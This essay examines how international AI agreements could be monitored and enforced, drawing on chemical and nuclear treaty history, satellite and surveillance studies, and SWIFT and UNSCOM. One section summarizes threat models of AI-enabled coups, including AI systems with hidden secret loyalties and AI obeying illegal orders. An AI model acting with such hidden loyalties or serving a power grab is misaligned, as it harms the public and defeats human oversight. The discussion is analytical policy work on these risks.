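After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, which killed about 43 people, OPCW members could still request a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called this "uncharted territory". Members instead suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. This was distributed punishment because no single state could veto it, but losing a vote did little harm to a government fighting for survival. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to specify which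 rights a violator would lose and to set a precedent for challenge inspections.

The fall of Syria's government in December 2024 changed the country's behavior. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria's state news agency said the country was destroying weapons that the old government had never declared (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). The inspectors had been right to doubt the old government's declaration, but the penalty seems to have contributed little to the outcome.

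In November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share, and it might have to pause its work in Syria (Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Dependence on members helps keep an enforcer from ruling them, but when a few members pay most of the bills, one of them can weaken enforcement for everyone by withholding payment, even without a veto.

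### Iran, from the first finding to the response

The IAEA's dealings with Iran show how long a penalty can take even when the violator has no veto. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. After an investigation, the agency reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The agency's Board of Governors would normally have then found Iran in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. But France, Germany and the United Kingdom were trying to negotiate a halt to Iran's uranium enrichment, and a referral might have ended the talks.

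Some of the evidence was also ambiguous. Inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium, which could have meant Iran was making material for a bomb. Iran said the particles had arrived on used equipment from abroad. In 2005 the IAEA concluded that its tests tended to support this explanation for most of them. A penalty based on the particles alone would have punished Iran for something it had probably not done, although it had hidden other work for 18 years.

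The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, with Russia and China abstaining, and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, three and a half years after the agency's first report. Russia voted for them only after winning an exemption for a reactor it was building in Iran.

Stronger sanctions followed, including a European ban on Iranian oil in 2012, which forced European refineries to find other suppliers. Iran kept installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had about 19,000 by 2013. In 2015 it accepted strict limits and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

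In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. Many foreign companies stopped trading with Iran rather than lose access to American banks and customers. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. A great power's sanctions can do damage even when no international body has found a violation, and such a finding may achieve little unless a great power backs it.

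In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in noncompliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, though it had prepared the attack long before, and the United States joined nine days later.

### What better detection can and cannot change

A violator is penalized only if every step from detection to penalty works. For example, if monitoring caught 60 percent of violations, a member made a formal accusation in 30 percent of those cases, and the group imposed a penalty after 30 percent of accusations, only 5.4 percent of violations would lead to a penalty.

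| Improvement | Violation caught | Member accuses | Group punishes | Overall chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 30% | 5.4% |
| Better detection | 95% | 30% | 30% | 8.6% |
| More willingness to accuse | 60% | 90% | 30% | 16.2% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 30% | 25.7% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why AI monitoring alone may do little for a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention. If members still hesitate to accuse and punish, near-perfect detection adds about three percentage points. But the steps can affect one another, since clearer evidence may make a state more willing to accuse and its rivals less able to defend the accused. People in the laboratory games were more willing to punish when the signals were reliable, but they had no allies to protect or trade to lose.

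### Automatic triggers

One remedy is to start inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. Leklem and Maheshwari observe that members tend not to request challenge inspections of a state with a powerful patron. They propose a global network that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection. Inspectors could then treat an ally of the United States or China like any other state.

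The main drawback is false alarms. If the network checked 1,000 data centers every month with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would order ten needless inspections a month. A team of five could do each one in a week, so together they would take 50 inspector-weeks. A staff of about 100, the size of the OPCW's inspectorate, could manage that. But if each alarm imposed a penalty instead of an inspection, the network would punish about 120 innocent operators a year. Automatic triggers therefore suit inspections much better than penalties. A state could still refuse to admit inspectors, but everyone would see the refusal.

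Someone also has to decide what counts as unusual. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no working criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response, and proposes a common framework. Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so members would have to keep revising any threshold they set. A powerful state that no longer has a say over individual inspections could still try to move the threshold. If one member ran the sensors, it could also suppress an alarm or cause one.

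The Iran deal had a trigger for penalties, known as snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but under snapback any of them could veto the vote to keep sanctions lifted and so ensure their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

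Russia and China had agreed to the snapback mechanism in 2015, but they rejected its use as invalid and did not accept that they had to apply the sanctions. Snapback kept them from vetoing the sanctions but did not secure their cooperation. It also needed a state to trigger it. A fully automatic version would remove that step, but governments would still have to stop the banned trade.

### Deterrence between AI powers

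Rival states could also punish each other directly, without a treaty body. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They argue that AI powers are already in this position because such projects are relatively easy to disrupt. To keep deterrence stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build AI facilities far from cities and make data centers more transparent.

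This is a harsh form of distributed enforcement. It needs no accuser in The Hague and no vote in the Security Council, and the states that punish have a strong motive because they fear for their own survival. Each state also judges its own case, and the accused has no recourse before the damage is done.

Deterrence depends heavily on how well rivals can see each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable signs of that progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than competing American models. Development may also happen at many sites, and a breakthrough may come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states must tell dangerous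 projects from ordinary AI services, but the AI Frontiers article argues that governments probably would not do so accurately and in time.

A false alarm could start a war. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year, and monitoring detects 90 percent of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of years without a bid. A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. If better monitoring cut the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the state would be wrong about one time in six, but a state that thinks its survival is at stake may attack on much weaker evidence.

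Collecting the evidence is also risky, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the methods behind it. Monitoring could therefore speed up the race it is supposed to restrain. The rival also has strong reasons to hide its progress and spread false information.

Even accurate deterrence may only delay progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it would slow both sides, but finds it implausible that it could halt progress permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, making the standoff dangerously unstable.

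War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are roughly equal and vulnerable to each other. A state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly may not accept either, which further weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons.

Deterrence is also mutual only among states that can carry out the threat. The United States and China might restrain each other this way, but most countries could not stop an American or Chinese project, even though either power could stop theirs. If one of the two learned to protect its own data centers and could still disable everyone else's, it could punish other states without fear of retaliation. It would then be a central ruler, although the arrangement began as deterrence between equals.

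## Automated surveillance inside states and who receives its alerts

Treaties offer few chances to measure the effects of monitoring, because there are not many and no two are alike. Governments monitor people inside their borders every day, and economists have measured some of the results. Three programs are worth comparing because they all automated the collection of information about rule-breaking, but each sent it to different people.

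| Program | Who received the information | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|
| Deforestation alerts in Peru | Indigenous communities | The communities, or the state if they asked it to act |
| Deforestation alerts in Brazil | A federal agency | The same agency |
| Air pollution monitors in China | The central government and the public | The central government |

### Alerts for communities in Peru

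Peru already had a national system that finds lost tree cover in satellite images, but such alerts rarely reach the people living in the forest in time to help. The nonprofit Rainforest Foundation US created a program to deliver them. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, tested the program in a randomized trial. The organizers drew lots in front of local Indigenous leaders to pick 39 of 76 communities. Each chose three monitors, who received training, monthly alerts and pay for a monthly patrol. The monitors reported what they found, and the community decided whether to confront those responsible or call the authorities. Most of the people cutting trees were outsiders, but they often had secret deals with a member or family inside the community.

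In the first year, the program saved an estimated 8.4 hectares of forest per community, a 52 percent reduction in losses. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19.4 hectares saved to 2.6 hectares of extra loss, so this trial alone does not rule out zero effect. In the second year the estimate fell to 3.3 hectares, and the interval again included zero. The savings came almost entirely from the half of the communities that had been losing the most forest. Five other trials of community monitoring ran alongside this one, and the six together show a smaller but statistically significant average reduction in overuse (p < 0.005).

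The program also changed how the communities governed themselves. Residents offered less money to support patrols and relied less on meetings and shared patrols to find out what was happening, although Slough and colleagues had expected better information to draw more people into protecting the forest. The share of residents who named the monitors as the authority over the forest rose by 22.5 percentage points. Slough and colleagues suggest that paid monitors replaced volunteer patrols, which had suffered because everyone hoped someone else would go. A tool meant for residents to use as equals thus created a group of specialists, though the community had chosen them and still decided what to do with their findings.

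The trial combined the alerts with training and pay, so it cannot isolate the alerts' effect. It measured tree loss, not penalties, so it is also unclear how often communities punished anyone. According to the World Resources Institute's *Beyond Satellite Monitoring* (2022), communities changed their governance to deal with members who cleared forest, and worked with prosecutors against illegal loggers. A community can discipline its own members but may need the state to deal with armed or well-financed outsiders. Nearby illegal activity made two of the 39 chosen communities too dangerous for program staff to visit.

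### Alerts for a federal agency in Brazil

From 2004, Brazil used a system called DETER to compare satellite images of the Amazon and flag places where forest had recently disappeared. The alerts went to Ibama, the federal agency that enforces environmental law. Its officers could then visit and issue fines, ban business on the land, or seize and destroy equipment. Speed mattered because the harshest penalties, such as destroying a tractor, required catching someone in the act. Officers who arrived a month after the clearing might find only an empty field and nobody who admitted to owning the land.

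The effect of enforcement is hard to measure because officers go where deforestation is worst, which makes enforcement look useless or even harmful. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to get around this problem. DETER could not detect clearing under clouds, so Ibama sent fewer officers to cloudy places, regardless of how much deforestation was happening there. Across 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, a 10-percentage-point increase in cloud cover reduced the number of fines by 5.6 percent. The researchers controlled for rain and temperature, which might affect deforestation directly, and checked whether places with fewer fines because of clouds lost more forest the next year.

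The estimates imply that increasing monitoring and enforcement by half would cut a municipality's deforestation by about 25 percent, though the standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 50 percent. In a simulation where enforcement stayed at its level before DETER, the Amazon lost 279,000 square kilometers of forest from 2007 to 2016, compared with an actual loss of 69,500. The simulated figure deserves less confidence because it extends an estimate based on modest changes in cloud cover to very different conditions.

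Assunção and colleagues could not tell whether enforcement worked by frightening people or by destroying their equipment. They used fines only as a sign that officers had been present, since Brazil collects few of the fines it issues. The study measures the combined effect of satellites and officers, so it does not show that alerts would help an agency with no officers to send.

*Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* credits coordination by the president's chief of staff with securing money, staff and strong political support for Ibama in the early years. That support could also be withdrawn. Climate Policy Initiative's *O Brasil sabe como deter o desmatamento na Amazônia* (2019) estimated that a proposed halving of the budget for environmental monitoring and enforcement could increase deforestation by 45 percent. In 2020, under President Jair Bolsonaro, deforestation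 in Brazil reached a 12-year high although the satellites were still sending alerts. When a single agency both receives the alerts and punishes violators, a government that loses interest in a rule can stop enforcing it everywhere at once.

### Pollution monitors that local officials could not adjust

China's central government set targets for reducing air pollution, and local governments reported their own progress. Officials who missed a target had a reason to lie. To prevent this, the central government introduced monitors that measured pollution and reported the results automatically.

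Cities switched to new monitors on different days. Real pollution should not jump on the day a new monitor starts working, so a sudden change in the reported figures suggests that the old ones were wrong. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the figures before and after the switch in 654 cases. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of airborne particle, rose 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

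In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was greater in poorer or more polluted cities. If the new instruments simply gave uniformly higher readings than the old ones, that would not explain this pattern. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, which suggests that residents had been underestimating the danger.

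The public gained something from this program, but only the central government could punish the officials. The study does not show whether it punished them, whether the air became cleaner as a result, or whether the figures are now safe from tampering by the central government. Automatic monitors stop local officials from deceiving their superiors, but they don't give local officials or residents a similar check on the central government.

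None of the three studies shows whether a community or a central agency makes better use of the same information. The Peruvian trial measured the effect of a new program in communities of about 500 people, while the Brazilian study measured the effect of more enforcement across a region half the size of continental Europe. Nobody has randomly assigned some places to have alerts sent to communities and others to have the same alerts sent to an agency. But satellite alerts appear to have helped both kinds of enforcer, so easier detection does not by itself favor central control. It probably gives more help to whoever already has the means to punish, which inside a state is usually the government.

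### How surveillance helps a ruler stay in power

Automated surveillance can help catch polluters and illegal loggers, who break rules that many citizens want the state to enforce. A ruler can also use similar technology against people whose only offense is opposing the ruler.

A government can use AI monitoring to identify its critics. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, from spying, which also reveals what they say. Computers made mass surveillance cheap years ago, but people still had to listen to the conversations. AI can now do that work, and Schneier, a security expert, expects an era of mass spying. A government could then search for everyone who has privately criticized it, instead of only those who have met a known critic.

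Surveillance can also prevent opponents from organizing. Suppose an organizer has to approach 50 people before a protest can happen, and the police have a 1 percent chance of noticing each conversation. The organizer has about a 60 percent chance of reaching all 50 unnoticed. If the police notice 10 percent of conversations, that chance falls to about half of 1 percent, so the protest is almost impossible to plan in secret even though most conversations are still private.

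*AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a 2026 essay by Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney, describes how surveillance leads people to censor themselves and conform. Penney argues that this effect is stronger when the threat comes from an authority, targets a person individually and leaves people unsure what will happen to them. The essay gives the example of Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities had blacklisted over unpaid loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized him at a major intersection. An electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number and called him untrustworthy, which also let everyone who saw it know that the cameras could recognize them.

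The third use is watching the ruler's own officials. Dictators depend on people who can lie to them, take bribes or plot against them, and hiring more people to watch the population adds to the number of officials the regime must watch. China's pollution monitors show how automation can reduce this problem. A similar system could check whether police officers are making the arrests they were told to make.

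### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

The best quantitative evidence on whether AI surveillance suppresses unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

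Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When a prefecture, typically a city and its surroundings, had more unrest in one quarter, its security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next. A one standard deviation increase in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. To check whether some other local change was causing both, they repeated the analysis using only unrest that they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm, for example, might affect whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

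Beraja and colleagues next tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather again. If AI helps police prevent unrest, weather that encourages unrest should cause less of it where they have already bought a lot of AI. They found that a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI had about a quarter less of this weather-related unrest. When they looked at AI and cameras together, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which suggests that automated analysis made the difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect a technologically advanced local government.

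The estimate for AI alone is only borderline significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval ranges from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The police did not buy AI at random, and places that bought a lot may have adopted other methods of control at the same time, although accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. The data come from news reports, which censorship could distort. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They do not claim that China is stable mainly because of AI.

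Repression also helped the companies that supplied the technology for it. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 49 percent. Many of these were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so technology that one government buys to control its population can become cheaper and better for others.

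These data end in 2020, before AI could understand conversations well. More recent evidence shows that AI surveillance is spreading, but there is less evidence about its effects. Schneier and Penney cite a report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, journalists and protesters, among others. They expect this to discourage dissent but don't measure whether it has. Americans can still sue the department and vote out the government that directs it, so the Chinese estimates may not apply to the United States.

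### Police and officials who could refuse an order

A ruler who learns about a protest still needs people to stop it. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power and ordered an elite KGB unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed. The plotters already knew where their opponents were, so better cameras would not have helped them.

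Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need, because AI systems that can do these people's jobs might not refuse. They describe three dangers. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could use exclusive access to the most capable AI to plan a coup, for example by finding ways to hack military systems.

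Large organizations are also bad at keeping secrets. If each official involved in an illegal order had a 3 percent chance of leaking it, an order that needed 100 officials would have only about a 5 percent chance of staying secret. If AI did most of the work and only five officials knew, the chance would be about 86 percent. Officials picked for their loyalty may leak less often, but automation would still help keep the secret because five loyal people are easier to find than 100.

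No government has replaced its army or police with AI, so the argument is mostly a forecast. In the Chinese data, however, police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small step toward replacement. The data don't show whether the remaining police were more obedient, but if the trend continued, fewer officers on the street would have to decide whether to act against a crowd.

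Some automated enforcement needs no officer. Schneier and Penney compare it to a speed camera that could enforce any rule, identify the offender and impose a fine immediately. They worry that such systems would be inflexible and hard to audit. A police officer could take into account that someone crossed the road illegally to escape an attacker, but a person fined by a machine would need some form of recourse.

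One proposed safeguard is to make AI systems refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that designers should build AI agents to obey important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them not to. They warn of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for a leader. Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits for secret loyalties, wider access to powerful systems, and rules against AI helping with coups.

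An AI that followed the law would help most in a country where the leader cannot change the law at will. A ruler who controls the legislature and courts could outlaw opposition, and the AI would then enforce the ban. Even in a democracy, perfect enforcement might prevent attitudes toward illegal behavior from changing. Schneier and Penney point out that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were illegal in many places before most people came to accept them. People had to break those laws for others to see that the behavior was acceptable.

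Replacing officials with automated systems can benefit the public, because human officials sometimes ignore crimes, take bribes and falsify pollution figures. But automation can replace the official who would refuse to fire on a crowd as well as the one who hides pollution to protect his career. Which matters more depends largely on who gives the orders and whether anyone can remove that person from power.

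### Whether citizens can watch back

The science fiction writer David Brin proposes letting everyone use surveillance. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society*, he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In the first, the images go only to the police. In the second, any citizen can look through any public camera, and there are cameras inside police headquarters too. Crime is low in both cities, but only people in the second can see what the police do to someone they have arrested.

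According to P2P Foundation's *Transparent Society*, Brin expects that if surveillance is banned, governments, criminals and the rich will still find ways to watch everyone else, while ordinary people will lose the ability to watch them. He therefore proposes "reciprocal transparency", meaning that if the police can watch the public, the public should be able to watch them too.

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), Schneier objected that equal access to information does not produce equal power. In his example, a police officer demands to see your identification and can then use your name to search databases and create a police record about you. You can ask for the officer's name in return, but you can do far less with it.

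Schneier's point applies even if citizens learn more than the government does. Suppose a ruler discovers that 1,000 people are planning a protest, and all 1,000 discover that the ruler has stolen public money. The ruler can have them arrested one at a time, but they can act on what they know only if many of them act together, or if a court or legislature acts for them. The same problem prevented members of a treaty from punishing a violation they all knew about.

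In *Privacy and Power* (2008), Schneier favors cameras trained on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, as well as laws that open government records to the public. He favors these measures because they reduce the difference in power between officials and citizens, whereas watching everybody increases it. He rejects only the part of Brin's bargain in which citizens also give up much of their own privacy.

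Brin's reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008), defends the view that people stay free when they know enough to hold one another accountable. In a 2013 blog post, he complained that critics overlook how citizens can help each other. In his view, a person facing a police officer is rarely alone, because a bystander may be filming and others can publish the video or take it to court. He considers the right to record the police the most important civil liberties issue in decades, and was pleased that American courts and the Obama administration recognized that right in 2013.

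This reply is persuasive where citizens have institutions that can act on what they see. A video of police violence may lead to a conviction in a country with independent courts, but where the ruler controls the courts, it may only help the police find out who filmed it. Brin's second city would therefore help preserve existing limits on power, but it is less clear that it could create limits where none exist. Schneier's objection also becomes stronger as AI reduces a ruler's need for public cooperation. Exposure can hurt a government that needs taxpayers to pay and soldiers to obey, but it does much less harm to a government that needs neither. In the same way, producers can discipline an enforcer that depends on their contributions.

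### From citizens to states

Findings about rulers and citizens apply only partly to relations among states. A government can install cameras on its own streets without asking permission, and residents cannot easily leave or fight back. States, by contrast, have armies and allies, can refuse inspectors, and can buy satellite images of the countries that watch them. The Chinese estimates therefore do not measure how well one state could suppress a coalition of others.

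The pollution study is probably the most relevant to a treaty on computing. Members that report their own computing would be tempted to lie, much as China's targets tempted local officials. Instruments that report automatically could reduce that problem. But a state could refuse the monitors, which China's cities could not do, and a national government has far better engineers for deceiving a sensor than a poor city does.

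Brazil's success is harder to repeat internationally because it depended on officers who could enter the forest and destroy equipment. No international agency can do that to a great power. States without much power are more like the Peruvian communities, which could discover a violation themselves but sometimes had to ask someone stronger to stop it.

The dispute between Brin and Schneier also applies to relations between states. If every state can see every large data center, a country with long-range missiles can use the information to choose targets, while a country without them can only protest. Brin would answer that weaker states can pool their evidence and act together. They have a better chance of doing so than most citizens under a dictator, since no world police force can arrest their leaders for trying. But a great power that could read all their diplomatic messages might be able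 to threaten or bribe the likely members before a coalition formed.

Surveillance at home can also weaken monitoring between states. Two of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification, whistleblowing and interviews, depend on staff who are willing to talk. An engineer who knows that AI reads every message and tracks every trip is much less likely to report a secret data center to foreign inspectors. If the government also automates most of the work there, few engineers will know enough to report it. A state could therefore use AI both to watch its own population and to hide treaty violations from other members. Inspectors would then have to rely more on evidence from satellites, chips and other technical sources, which a great power has more means to manipulate.

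## How control of monitoring systems becomes power over their users

If others have to use a monitoring system, the state that controls it can gain power over them without falsifying anything. It can read what passes through the system and threaten to shut them out. Most research on this concerns banking and the internet, where companies built systems for ordinary business and governments later found other uses for them.

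### Watching and cutting off

Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. If 100 banks want to exchange messages directly, they need 4,950 separate connections, but if they all go through one hub, they need only 100. New users also tend to join the network that most others already use, and unhappy users gain little by leaving on their own. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a state with power over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or cut some users off, the "chokepoint effect".

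To turn a network's hub into a source of power over the network's users, a state needs three things. The network must be so concentrated that users can't easily go around the hub. The state must have physical or legal authority over the hub. It must also have laws and agencies that let it use that authority. The oil market is not concentrated enough, because a country that one seller refuses to supply can usually buy from another.

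The internet shows why laws and agencies matter. By one estimate that Farrell and Newman cite, 70 percent of the world's web traffic went through data centers in northern Virginia. The National Security Agency collected enormous amounts of data from American companies and cables. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency. But the United States used its position much more for surveillance than to cut countries off. It had committed itself to keeping online business largely free of government control, and it had few legal means of making technology companies cut off a foreign country. It also thought that an open internet served its interests.

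Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Whoever controls a hub can gain that advantage merely by threatening to cut off users, so counting the users who have lost access would understate the controller's power.

Farrell and Newman studied two networks in which the United States was unusually strong, and present these cases only as a check on whether their theory is plausible. The cases show how a hub can become a source of power, but they don't establish how often this happens. Chip tracking seems to meet all three conditions, though this is an inference. Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips outside China, the company is American, and a US agency already regulates its exports and audits its customers.

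### SWIFT, from bank cooperative to sanctions tool

In the early 1970s, banks sent international payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own messaging system and hoped to profit by getting other banks to use it. Competitors in Europe and the United States worried about depending on a rival, and in 1973 a group of them founded a cooperative, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT). They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the competition between New York and London. SWIFT carries messages about payments but does not move the money.

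When SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopolistic position and must give other institutions open access, which made even more of them dependent on it. Although the banks had avoided depending on one competitor, nearly all of them depended on SWIFT by 2016, when about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year.

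Governments noticed how useful SWIFT's records could be. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator and telling investigators to ask the banks. It resisted such pressure until after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US Treasury subpoenaed its records. Refusing was especially hard because SWIFT kept a copy at a data center in Virginia. The Treasury's program was secret until The New York Times revealed it in June 2006. Some European politicians objected, but according to Farrell and Newman, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved as long as Washington shared what it learned.

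SWIFT became a tool for excluding banks in 2012. Nineteen Iranian banks used it in 2010. In January 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear program, and on February 2 a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected them. Lifting that ban was one of Iran's top priorities in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

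The United States had not done this alone. Farrell and Newman think it might have struggled to act against united European opposition, because SWIFT is based in Belgium. They also think the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, because its decision-making is fragmented.

That limit on American power was weaker than it looked. In 2018 the United States left the Iran deal and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. The EU opposed this, but SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. An AI monitoring body in Geneva that depended on American chips or cloud servers could face similar pressure, even if its founding treaty made it neutral.

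### How UN inspections in Iraq became a source of intelligence

SWIFT's founders never meant it to monitor anyone. In Iraq, the United States gathered intelligence through a body whose only purpose was to verify disarmament.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq got rid of its prohibited weapons. Iraqi security units kept moving evidence before inspectors arrived. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector, suggested that his colleagues carry radio scanners to pick up the units' messages, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the idea in 1996.

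According to a Washington Post report from January 8, 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, the inspectors then recorded coded messages and sent them to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The results came back too late to stop anyone from hiding weapons, but they revealed how Iraq hid them. The units that hid weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein and used the same radio frequencies for both jobs, so inspectors listening for hidden weapons also heard his bodyguards.

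In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic devices that sent the messages to the NSA. At UNSCOM, it let only the new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy see the results. US officials said the devices were safer for inspectors, who would have been in danger if Iraqis had caught them carrying scanners. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) quotes Ritter's view that the Americans "bullied their way in" and shared nothing afterward. Butler denied letting them take charge.

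The United States said it gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not check this, and at one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report of March 2, 1999, about a separate operation that reportedly had nothing to do with UNSCOM's work. According to the report, American technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas were meant to intercept Iraqi military communications. The evidence comes from unnamed officials. Both of UNSCOM's chairmen denied knowing about the operation, and the White House declined to comment directly.

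The inspections had already ended when newspapers reported these revelations in January 1999. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and stopped UNSCOM's remaining monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before American and British air strikes in December. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* suggested that the newspaper reports might have destroyed what was left of UNSCOM's credibility. Some of the reports said the intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for the December strikes. Lynch found this unclear, although the bombs did hit several organizations that UNSCOM had been investigating.

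In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the UK's Iraq Inquiry, attributes the change to allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western intelligence agencies had used it to spy. UNMOVIC was to hire its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) reports that under UNMOVIC's plan, governments could give it intelligence but would not receive any in return.

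This rule makes spying through inspectors harder, but governments that supply intelligence can still choose what to tell the inspectors. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, knew that some of this intelligence would be false, and said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that he wanted a professional to assess it critically.

Restarting the inspections took much longer than writing new rules. At least two-thirds of UNSCOM's staff had left by June 2000. 1 Earth Media republished a report in which Blix said that Iraq refused UNMOVIC's inspections for nearly three years. Iraq therefore went almost four years without inspections. The spying scandal was one reason, but Iraq also wanted the UN to lift sanctions first.

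### A network that sends its data to every member

The network for detecting nuclear tests works very differently. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna coordinates it and counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026). They detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

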